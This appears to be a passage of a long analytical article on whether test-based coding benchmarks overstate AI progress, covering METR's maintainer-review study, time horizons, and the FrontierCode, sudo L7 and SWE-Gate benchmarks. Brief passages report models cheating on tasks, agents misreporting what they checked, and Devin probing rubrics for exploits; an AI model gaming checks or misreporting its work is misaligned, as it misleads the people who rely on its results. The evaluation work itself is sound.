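After the adjustment, the average merge rate is 24.2 percentage points below the average test score. Without it, the gap is 34.9 points.

| Patches compared | Test score minus merge rate |
|---|---|
| All three projects, unadjusted | 34.9 points |
| All three projects, adjusted | 24.2 points |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 points |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 points |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 points |

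The first two gaps are enough to calculate the underlying rates. The adjustment divides the merge rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. That increase is 10.7 points, so the unadjusted merge rate must be about 23% and the adjusted rate about 33%. The average test score is then about 58%. The maintainers therefore rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR's summary that they would reject "roughly half" lies between the two. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that the share rejected ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model, which fits the unadjusted figures.

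Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 golden patches, or 68%. With so few patches, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap of 24 points is therefore a rough estimate. It would be about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. There is clearly some gap, since it would disappear only if the true rate were about 40%, which is very unlikely given this sample.

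The choice of reviewers adds more uncertainty. One person reviewed all the pytest patches and another all the Sphinx patches, so pytest's large gap could reflect the project's high standards or just that maintainer's. METR's intervals account for the random selection of patches, but not for which maintainers answered the email. Four other maintainers might have produced a noticeably different average.

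METR tested whether maintainers were rejecting patches only for lacking finishing touches. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to a merge, a standard that about 85% of the golden patches met. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. If every accepted patch also met the 80% standard, about two-thirds of the rejected patches (23.8 of the 34.9 points) fell short of it, so most rejections were not over finishing touches. METR describes the adjusted results as very similar to its main ones. Dividing by the golden patches' 85% rate instead of 68% gives an adjusted gap of about 18 points, which is smaller but still large.

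### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not resolve the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Faulty core functionality was a common reason for rejection, even though all these patches had passed the tests. In the Hacker News discussion *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged*, started by mustaphah (2026), one reader estimated from METR's chart that about a quarter of the passing patches did not solve the problem. Re-tests of other SWE-bench patches had found a tenth to a fifth of them wrong. Maintainers may notice errors that new tests miss, but without CI they may also have misjudged some working code. If the reader's estimate is right, as many as 35 of every 100 passing patches solved the problem but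 still weren't good enough to merge.

Maintainers rarely cited damage to other parts of the project as their reason for rejecting code, as Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul pointed out to LeadDev. This is expected, because the pass-to-pass tests check for that kind of damage.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found faulty core functionality in more of its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was barely higher. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and failed on code quality instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, and its improvement was mainly in code quality.

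GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models. This is the clearest sign in the study that tests can misrank models, though it comes from one OpenAI model in one scaffold, which may have suited Claude better.

Ritter thinks good style is largely the maintainer's opinion. It is, but a contributor has to satisfy that opinion to get a patch merged, and the same maintainers accepted human patches much more often. Readers on Hacker News disagreed about how strict a project should be. One thought that rejecting a patch over a code comment was pedantic and weakened the findings. Another replied sarcastically that a project could always let its code slowly deteriorate.

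### Time horizon

METR also expressed the gap as a difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR popularized this measure in 2025, and forecasters often use it to track AI progress.

The people who screened SWE-bench Verified had estimated a range of times for each task. METR replaced each range with its geometric mean, so "15 minutes to 1 hour" becomes √(15 × 60), or 30 minutes. It then fitted a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to the length t of the task:

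P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log t)))

The values of a and b are fitted to the model's results. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length t at which that chance is one half, where log t = a/b. METR fitted one curve that counted passing the tests as success and another that used the maintainer's decision instead.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
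|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR calls this a roughly sevenfold overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 drops from second place to level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than a year older.

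These ratios look much worse than the merge rates because a time horizon can magnify a moderate difference in success. If a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets four times longer, a stricter standard that cuts its odds to a quarter on every task makes the horizon 16 times shorter. METR also appears to have used unadjusted decisions here, so part of the drop reflects strictness that maintainers also applied to human patches.

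The exact horizons in minutes don't mean much either. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extend its curves beyond the data to estimate some of the horizons. METR considers the large drop its most robust finding from this analysis.

The sevenfold figure also shouldn't be applied to METR's better-known time horizons, which come from a separate collection of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that collection has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. Time horizon estimates depend heavily on what counts as success. An eWeek article from July 2026 reports that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

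Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. A sevenfold gap is about 2.8 doublings, which would take 8 to 17 months. On this view, a forecaster who relied on test scores would expect mergeable work about a year too early. But this assumes that the horizon measured by maintainers' decisions doubles as fast as the one measured by tests, which METR couldn't establish. Its 95% interval for the difference runs from a doubling time 158 months longer by maintainers' decisions to one 2 months shorter.

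### Good patches that failed the tests

METR's main analysis counts every patch that failed the tests as rejected. METR checked 31 of these patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

OpenAI's audit a few weeks earlier, which found 82 flawed tasks, does not necessarily contradict this. OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed, and the 82 make up just 16.4% of the full benchmark.

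OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests would reject a good solution, while METR counted rejected patches that were good. A patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong, or it can work but be too badly written to merge.

Suppose 16.4% of METR's 95 issues, or about 16, had unfair tests that every model failed. With five models, those issues would account for about 78 of the 210 or so failures, or 37%. On the other issues, the models passed about two-thirds of the time, and maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches. If both rates also applied to the unfair issues, maintainers would have accepted 0.37 × 0.67 × 0.40, or about 10%, of all failed patches, which is two or three of 27. Finding no more than one would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so the two results are compatible.

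The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample, one in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. If the true rate were 10%, good patches among the failures would add only about four points to the unadjusted merge rate.

### One attempt and no feedback

The agents had one attempt at each issue and never saw the maintainers' comments. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the golden patches are their final versions, so METR was comparing AI first drafts with finished human work. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better?* guessed that maintainers accept fewer than half of human pull requests at first review. If so, part of the gap would also appear in human first drafts. METR's study can't test this because it didn't include those drafts.

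METR itself stresses this limit. It doesn't claim that the models can't write mergeable patches, and it thinks better prompts and feedback could fix many of the quality problems. If one round of comments had been enough to fix every patch that was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted merge rate would have risen from about 23% to 34%. For patches that were further off, a maintainer might have preferred to start again.

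Feedback doesn't always help. In mustaphah's thread, one programmer describes asking GPT-5.4 for a small piece of Rust code. It worked but was about 480 lines long and hard to follow. After the programmer suggested some simplifications, the next version was easier to follow but longer than 600 lines, and the programmer then cut it to under 230 by hand. Another reader had more success with Gemini 3 Pro by starting a new conversation and asking it to simplify the code, which removed about 60% of it. The maintainers in METR's study would have had to spend time on such exchanges, and the merge rate after several rounds wouldn't reflect that time.

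METR suggests a future study comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision. Such a study would be more useful to a company deciding whether to use an agent. But one attempt is the right comparison for interpreting a benchmark score, since the model also gets only one attempt on the benchmark.

The scaffold may also have lowered the agents' performance. Epoch AI's scores tend to be lower than those AI companies report for the same models, and METR used runs from before Epoch AI updated its setup. METR guesses that the scaffold lowered test scores and merge rates about equally, but it hasn't checked.

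### Did merge rates rise more slowly than test scores?

Over the period covered by the five models, the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. METR calls this only weak evidence, because the standard error is 5.5 points and the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The difference also varies by project. The merge rate rose 21.4 points a year more slowly than the test score for Sphinx and 23.7 points more slowly for pytest, but 12.1 points faster for scikit-learn.

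When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Merge rates could therefore be rising much more slowly than test scores, or somewhat faster.

Even if the 9.6-point difference is real, it doesn't mean that passing patches got worse. Without the adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points a year. Together the two figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and unadjusted merge rates by about 12.5. Test scores averaged 58% and merge rates 23%, so maintainers accepted about 40% of passing patches. If that share had stayed constant, the merge rate would have risen by 0.40 × 28, or about 11 points a year, which is close to the 12.5 implied by the figures. The gap in points therefore widened mainly because more patches passed. Relative to their averages, both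 rates rose by about half per year, so the tests overstated progress in points but not in relative terms.

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, went further and argued that merge rates had stopped rising. It compared three descriptions of METR's five merge rates: a rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and no change at all. To test each, the author left out one model at a time, fitted the description to the other four and used it to predict the missing merge rate. The average squared error was 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change. The author concluded that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

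Those errors are very close. Their square roots, which give the size of a typical miss, are about 11 percentage points for the line and 10 for the constant. The method also puts a line at a disadvantage when there are only five points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model from 2024, so predicting its merge rate with a line means extending a trend from four models released over about eight months in 2025.

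The author can see a large improvement in the chart between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR saw it too, but the test also favors no change there. Because the test misses the most obvious change in the data, it is too weak to show that nothing changed afterwards.

Readers of the LessWrong version objected to METR's mix of five models: three mid-range Sonnet models, one larger Opus model and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 is the second newest, and its poor code quality lowers the end of the line, so the apparent plateau may partly be a difference between companies. A Hacker News reader objected to METR's straight line because it would eventually pass 100%. The person who wrote the re-analysis replied that a curve that levels off fits these few points about equally well, which seems right.

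### Models released since the study

The newest model in METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Entropic Thoughts acknowledged in March 2026 that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models. No one appears to have repeated METR's experiment with models from 2026.

Many programmers noticed an improvement soon after the last model in METR's study came out. In January 2026, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, felt like an inflection point at which much harder coding problems became solvable. But Entropic Thoughts observes that people made similar claims throughout 2025, when METR's data show at most a modest rise in merge rates. METR's more recent tests point to fast progress, though not on code review. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty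 and colleagues, 2026) reported that the skills useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Some indirect evidence comes from a US export-control order that cut developers off from Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, starting on June 12, 2026. Most of those using it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared their work before and during the interruption and found that their merge rates barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper. Five model upgrades in 2026 didn't reliably increase merged work either, but starting to use a coding agent made a much larger difference.

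Hua's result doesn't rule out that the newer model wrote better patches. Developers usually correct an agent's code before they propose it, so with a weaker model they may have to do more work without projects accepting a smaller share of their pull requests. The amount of merged work also depends on how much reviewers have time to read. To find out whether newer models write more mergeable patches, someone would have to give maintainers the unedited patches, as METR did.

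## FrontierCode and grading by maintainers' criteria

METR's method requires maintainers to read every patch, so each new model means another round of reviews. FrontierCode, a benchmark that the company Cognition released in June 2026, needs the maintainers' judgment only once, in advance. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the rubrics, one for each task, listing the criteria a patch has to meet in their projects. Programs and a language model then check every new patch against the task's rubric.

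The benchmark has 150 tasks from 36 projects, and the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some tasks combine several pull requests or start from a free-form request instead of an issue. The agent gets a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

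### Six ways to check a patch

Each criterion in a rubric uses one of six methods.

| Method | What happens | The patch meets the criterion if |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | A program adds the maintainer's tests to the project and runs them | the tests pass |
| Command | A program runs a command, such as the project's build or style check | the command reports no error |
| Reverse-classical | A program runs the agent's own tests on the original, unfixed code | the tests fail |
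| Adaptive classical | A language model adjusts the tests or the code so that they fit together, then a program runs the tests | the adjusted tests pass |
| Scope | A program, sometimes with a language model, compares the changes with set limits | the changes stay within the limits |
| Prompt | A language model scores the patch against written instructions | the score reaches a threshold |

Classical tests and commands serve the same purpose as a project's CI. The reverse-classical method checks whether the agent wrote useful tests, which SWE-bench doesn't measure. It requires the agent's tests to fail on the broken code, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. But a test that always fails would also meet this requirement, so a rubric has to check that the agent's tests pass on the fixed code too. The method is weaker for new features, where a test can fail on the old code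 just because it calls a function that doesn't exist yet.

Scope criteria can restrict which files the agent changes or how many lines it adds. A language model can also check that the changes stay inside a particular function. These limits catch the unrelated edits that reviewers dislike, but a tight line limit could reject a sound solution that needs more code than the maintainer's.

Adaptive tests address the problem OpenAI found in pylint, where a correct patch failed because its helper function wasn't named get_annotation. Cognition's tool, mutagent, could change the name in the test to match the patch and then run the test as usual. But if the language model also changes an expected result, a wrong patch could pass.

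Cognition prefers ordinary tests for anything a program can check reliably. It uses a language model to assess readability, design and adherence to the project's conventions by comparing the patch with the maintainer's instructions.

### Blocking criteria and weights

The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking and gives it a weight. Blocking criteria are those that would stop a merge. They include correctness, but can also cover speed or scope. Non-blocking criteria cover matters such as style and readability that wouldn't necessarily stop a merge. A patch passes if it meets every blocking criterion, and its score is then

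score = weight of the criteria it meets / weight of all criteria

If it misses any blocking criterion, its score is zero.

Suppose a rubric has two blocking criteria, for correct behavior (weight 4) and scope (weight 2), and three non-blocking ones, for readability (2), naming (1) and type declarations (1). A patch that misses only naming and type declarations meets criteria worth 8 of the 10 points, so it scores 80%. A patch that misses only scope also meets criteria worth 8 points, but it scores zero because scope is blocking.

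Blocking criteria affect published results far more than non-blocking criteria do. Cognition (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% on the full set of tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, passing patches scored 93% on average, so non-blocking criteria lowered the model's score by less than four points and blocking criteria lowered it by 42. Part of that 93% is automatic, because a passing patch has met every blocking criterion and those criteria count toward its score. Still, a FrontierCode score is close to a plain pass rate, and it depends heavily on which criteria the maintainers made blocking.

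### The LOG_WARNING task

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ tool. The agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning in the program. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and always sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages.

Warnings that run over several lines are the hard part. Calling LOG_WARNING for each line would repeat the prefix, so the maintainer's rubric requires one call with all the lines attached. With a made-up message, it looks like this:

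```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used LOG_WARNING for only the first line and sent the others directly to standard error, which C++ calls std::cerr:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the program's output could tell them apart. If the project later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, Claude's version would send only the first line of each warning to the file and still print the rest on the screen. The criterion is blocking, so Claude's patch scores zero.

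The criterion is reasonable, but making it blocking is debatable. The task description calls for the new function wherever the program prints "warning:" and a message, so a developer could think the later lines, which have no prefix, don't count. A maintainer could also fix the problem in a minute or ask the contributor to do it. Claude's patch isn't strictly mergeable because it needs a correction first, but it gets the same zero as a patch that crashes the program. METR's reviewers recorded this difference by estimating how much work each patch still needed.

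### How Cognition tests a rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to cheat the rubric by writing a wrong or incomplete solution that passes. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. If either succeeds, the author strengthens the criteria. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the rubric is too rigid.

The author also writes four solutions of different quality, aiming for scores spread between 0 and 100%. Checking each patch separately isn't enough, because two patches can both work and the rubric should still give the better one a higher score.

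An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review every task. For a random subset, researchers also solve the task to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Solving the tasks is probably the best protection against over-strict criteria, because an author who knows the rubric will find it hard to think of a valid solution that fails it.

### Scores at launch

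Cognition published results for three sets of tasks: the hardest 50 (Diamond), the hardest 100 (Main), and all 150 (Extended). It ran each model five times at every reasoning effort and reported the results from the effort with the best average.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main | 34.3% | 16% |
| Extended | 51.8% | 37% |

Because the sets are nested, these figures also give approximate scores for the easier tasks. Claude scores about 2 × 34.3 − 13.4, or 55%, on the 50 tasks that are in Main but not in Diamond, and about 3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3, or 87%, on the easiest 50. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model at launch, scores about 28% and 79% on the same groups. The two models are therefore fairly close on the easiest tasks, and Claude's 13.4% on Diamond depends as much on how Cognition chose those tasks as on how often Claude writes mergeable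 code.

The Diamond scores are also uncertain. Claude scored 13.4%, with a 95% margin of error of up to about 4 points if its five runs of each task were independent, or as much as 9 points if all five always gave the same result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, so the 7-point gap could be partly luck. Claude also used up to four times as many tokens as GPT-5.5.

### The unexplained rise in version 1.1

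*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 46.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the Main set of FrontierCode 1.1, up from 34.3% at launch a month earlier.

One known change is in the internet rules. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version allows legitimate internet use but gives a zero to any run flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. The zeros can't raise a score, but access to documentation might if version 1.0 restricted internet use more.

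Part of the rise may come from a change in the measure. The 34.3% was a weighted score, while Pan and colleagues label their figures as pass rates. If Claude's passing patches scored 93% on average, as Claude Sonnet 5's did, a score of 34.3% would correspond to a pass rate of about 37%, which would explain two or three of the 12 points. The rest must have another cause, such as revised criteria, corrected tasks or a different scaffold. Cognition warned on 30 June that coming adjustments might slightly change the relative rankings.

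Whatever the cause, the 12-point rise is larger than the 8-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on version 1.1. Comparing an old model's score on version 1.0 with a new model's score on version 1.1 would therefore overstate the progress between them.

### FrontierCode compared with a test-based benchmark

Comparisons within version 1.1 are safer. Pan and colleagues also report results for the same models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which grades only with tests.

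| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.5% | 38.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 77.8% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 43.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.5% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 73.5% | 30.1% |
| Composer 2.5 | 71.6% | 25.6% |

GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 2.3 points on the tests but by 18.5 points on FrontierCode. It also overtakes Claude Opus 4.7 on FrontierCode, whereas in METR's study the older GPT-5 did worse relative to Claude models when maintainers judged the code. These results show that models with similar test scores can score very differently on a benchmark with wider criteria. The grading alone doesn't explain the differences, because FrontierCode's tasks are also different and harder.

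From Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the test score rose 3.9 points and the FrontierCode score rose 8.0. But the newer model failed 20% less often on the tests and only 13% less often on FrontierCode, so which benchmark shows faster progress depends on the scale, as it did with METR's merge rates.

### Why scores fell in version 2.0

In October 2026 Cognition replaced the tasks with larger ones and raised the standard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists eight models' scores on both versions.

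| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of the old score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models grew from 11 points to 28. SWE-2, Cognition's own model, dropped from third place to sixth, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed Kimi K3. Otherwise the order stayed the same.

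The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the projects are 25% larger. There are also 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the new requirements test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means inferring unstated needs from the instructions and the code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

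A rough calculation suggests how much the extra criteria could explain. Suppose a model is as likely to meet each new blocking criterion as each old one, and that the criteria are independent. With 43% more of them, a pass rate of p becomes p^1.43. Treating the scores as pass rates, the predictions are:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Predicted with 43% more criteria | Actual, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
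| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 42% | 45.5% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 37% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 31% | 17.7% |

The extra criteria would be enough to explain the whole drop for Claude Opus 5.5 and about half of it for SWE-2 and Kimi K3. The calculation probably overstates the effect, since a patch that misses one criterion is likely to miss others too. The rest of the drop could come from the larger tasks, or from new criteria that are harder to meet than the old ones.

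Some of the new gap between models on FrontierCode 2.0 probably comes from differences in their ability to solve hard problems, not in how well they meet maintainers' standards. Version 1.1 had put GPT-6 Astra, SWE-2 and Kimi K3 within ten points of one another. Version 2.0 separates them in much the same way as Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks graded automatically and without criteria written by maintainers. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports Terminal-Bench 4 scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 27.3% for SWE-2 and 21.5% for Kimi K3.

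The two causes are also hard to separate in principle, because a larger patch gives a maintainer more to write criteria about. Cognition could isolate the effect of stricter criteria by writing new rubrics for the version 1.1 tasks and applying them to the patches it already has.

### A benchmark from a company that competes on it

Cognition sells Devin and trains its own coding models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. All ten researchers credited with FrontierCode are also authors of *SWE-1.7*, which describes the benchmark and the model as products of the same principles of good software engineering. Cognition could be training its models to satisfy the preferences that its benchmark rewards, even if it copies none of the tasks into its training data.

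The published results show little sign that Cognition tuned its models to FrontierCode. Cognition trained SWE-1.7 from a Kimi K2.7 model, and the training removed 17% of that model's failures on FrontierCode, 16% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 32% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the largest gain wasn't on Cognition's own benchmark. SWE-2 started from Kimi K3 and beats it by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 6.2 on version 2.0 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4. If Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the tasks in version 1.1, its lead should have shrunk on the new tasks in version 2.0.

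Cognition also ranks Anthropic's and OpenAI's models above its own, but it has a commercial tie to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Cognition's senior vice president of research has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin.

Outsiders can't settle such questions, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode "Not enough info". *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) had to leave it out of part of a comparison of nine benchmarks for the same reason. A partial release is possible. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a similar benchmark with 100 expert-written tasks, publishes 24 of them with their graders and keeps the rest private.

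### The 81% claim

The launch post uses the figure of 81% for two different claims. According to its introduction, FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. According to a later section, FrontierCode makes 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". Misclassifications include false negatives as well as false positives.

The difference could be large. Suppose SWE-Bench Pro wrongly accepted 20 patches (false positives) and wrongly rejected another 20. Cutting only the false positives by 81% would leave about 24 of the 40 errors, a reduction of about 40%. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 8.

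Lu and colleagues base the figure on an analysis of agents' runs, and conclude that FrontierCode provides the most accurate ranking available. A low error rate doesn't establish this, because a few errors can put two models with similar scores in the wrong order if most of the errors count against the same model. The claim also concerns only telling right patches from wrong ones, which is one part of deciding whether a patch is mergeable.

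### Do projects really require this much?

FrontierCode's criteria could reject patches that a project would accept, even if, as Lu and colleagues write, any pull request meeting the criteria would be approved. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says it often found subtle problems in the projects' own solutions during its reviews. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

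The project merged the code because its reviewers missed that vulnerability. A maintainer who knew about it would surely have refused. A benchmark that requires the corrected version measures whether a patch would pass an unusually careful audit, which few real pull requests get.

Some reference solutions may differ from the merged pull requests because the task combines several pull requests or asks for something slightly different, and others may only have tidier code, so the 80% doesn't mean that four in five merged pull requests would fail. Cognition could find out how many would fail by grading the original pull requests with its rubrics, at least for tasks where the request is the same. METR got a human baseline from golden patches. FrontierCode has no such baseline, so Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% could be far below what human contributors achieve or close to it.

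OpenAI treated unstated requirements as a flaw in SymPy's tests, but Cognition deliberately includes them in version 2.0's thoroughness criteria if an agent could infer them from the instructions and the code. A project might still merge a patch that fails to meet one of these requirements.

### Do model judges agree with maintainers?

FrontierCode's launch post doesn't report how often its model judge agrees with the maintainers who wrote the criteria. Berndt and colleagues point out that a language model assigns the rubric scores, and that researchers still need to establish how well those scores reflect code quality. They plan to investigate whether static analysis, which examines code without running it, could replace some of the model's judgments.

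The best available figure comes from a different benchmark, made by the data company Surge AI and described in *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026). It has 60 tasks by senior engineers, with 1,287 criteria. Three candidate model judges each agreed with a software engineer on 85 to 86% of verdicts on single criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. The study doesn't give a figure for GPT-6 Sol, the judge that the benchmark uses. Surge AI chose that model in an internal comparison, partly because it was much cheaper than others of similar quality.

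An agreement rate of 85% may be less impressive than it sounds, because engineers and judges who each passed 80% of criteria at random would agree 68% of the time. Small error rates on single criteria also compound when failing any one blocking criterion fails the patch. The *sudo L7* tasks have about six blocking criteria each. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of the blocking criteria that a patch had met, and its errors were independent, a patch that met all six would pass only 0.95^6, or 74%, of the time. FrontierCode reduces this risk by using tests wherever it can.

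Random errors of this kind lower every model's score but largely average out over many tasks when the aim is to rank models. Biases don't average out, and Heiner and colleagues cite research showing that model judges tend to favor longer answers and their own output. A judge from one company could therefore favor that company's models, and running it more often wouldn't remove that bias.

For the same reason, consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) found that a model judge gave consistent scores when it reused a rubric. On one benchmark, its scores for failed patches from 15 systems also ranked the systems in an order that agreed with their test results. That supports using the rubrics in place of tests, but it doesn't show that a maintainer would agree with them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* plans to have an independent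 judge check a sample of its graders' verdicts and to publish how often the judge and graders disagree.

A direct check of FrontierCode would need maintainers who hadn't written the rubrics. They could decide whether to merge each patch in a sample without seeing its score, and Cognition could compare their decisions with the rubric results. The sample would have to include patches that failed the rubric, such as Claude's LOG_WARNING patch, to show whether the blocking criteria are too strict.

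For now, the closest thing to an outside check is comparing rankings on *sudo L7* and FrontierCode 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points on FrontierCode and by 15 on *sudo L7*. Grok 4.7 leads Kimi K3 by 11 points on FrontierCode, but both pass 12.2% of attempts on *sudo L7*. Some of this disagreement is expected, because FrontierCode grades only the patch, while an agent also fails *sudo L7* if it misreports what it has checked.

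## SWE-Gate, SlopCodeBench and SWE-CoWork: testing more than the reported issue

FrontierCode uses a language model to judge some of its criteria, and model judges make mistakes. Three other benchmarks from 2026 grade code only with programs, but check more than whether a patch fixes the reported issue. SWE-Gate adds requirements from code reviews, SlopCodeBench makes agents extend their own earlier code, and SWE-CoWork gives them large assignments in a simulated company. Each paper also tests whether extra instructions or information help, which bears on METR's view that better prompts could fix many of the faults that lead maintainers to reject AI patches.

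### Turning review comments into tests

A contributor to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, wanted to let users leave certain extra fields out of their output. The first version of the patch worked, but it changed a public data format that other programs could depend on. A reviewer objected and suggested adding a parameter instead, which the contributor did. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that a reviewer's request can have its own test. One test checks that the fields disappear from the output, and another checks that code written for the old format still works.

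The researchers collected comments like this from merged pull requests in established Python projects. A language model split the comments into individual requests and kept only the explicit ones. A program then removed requests that were vague or concerned only documentation, tests, formatting, naming or typos. In a second round, a language model kept a request only if it added something to the issue, a test could check it separately, and a developer could plausibly fix the issue without meeting it.

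Models may have memorized the fixes for the original issues, so He and colleagues didn't reuse those issues. An AI agent looked for a similar situation in another project, put a bug into the code there and wrote an issue describing the symptoms. The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python projects.

One task uses pandas, a library for working with tables of data. Pandas can save a table in the format of the statistics program Stata, but not if the table contains complex numbers. According to the issue, pandas should stop with an explicit error in that case. The review requirement is that the error message must name the unsupported data type. The agent deleted the code that raises the error, so pandas accepted such tables silently.

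The functional test tries to save a table with a column of complex numbers and passes if pandas raises an error. The constraint test also checks that the error message contains "complex128", the name of the type.

Each task also has two reference patches. The non-compliant patch fixes the bug but breaks the review requirement, in this case by raising an error that doesn't name the type. The compliant patch does both. A task enters the benchmark only if its tests give these results:

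| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original project | pass | – |
| With the bug | fail | – |
| With the bug and the non-compliant patch | pass | fail |
| With the bug and the compliant patch | pass | pass |

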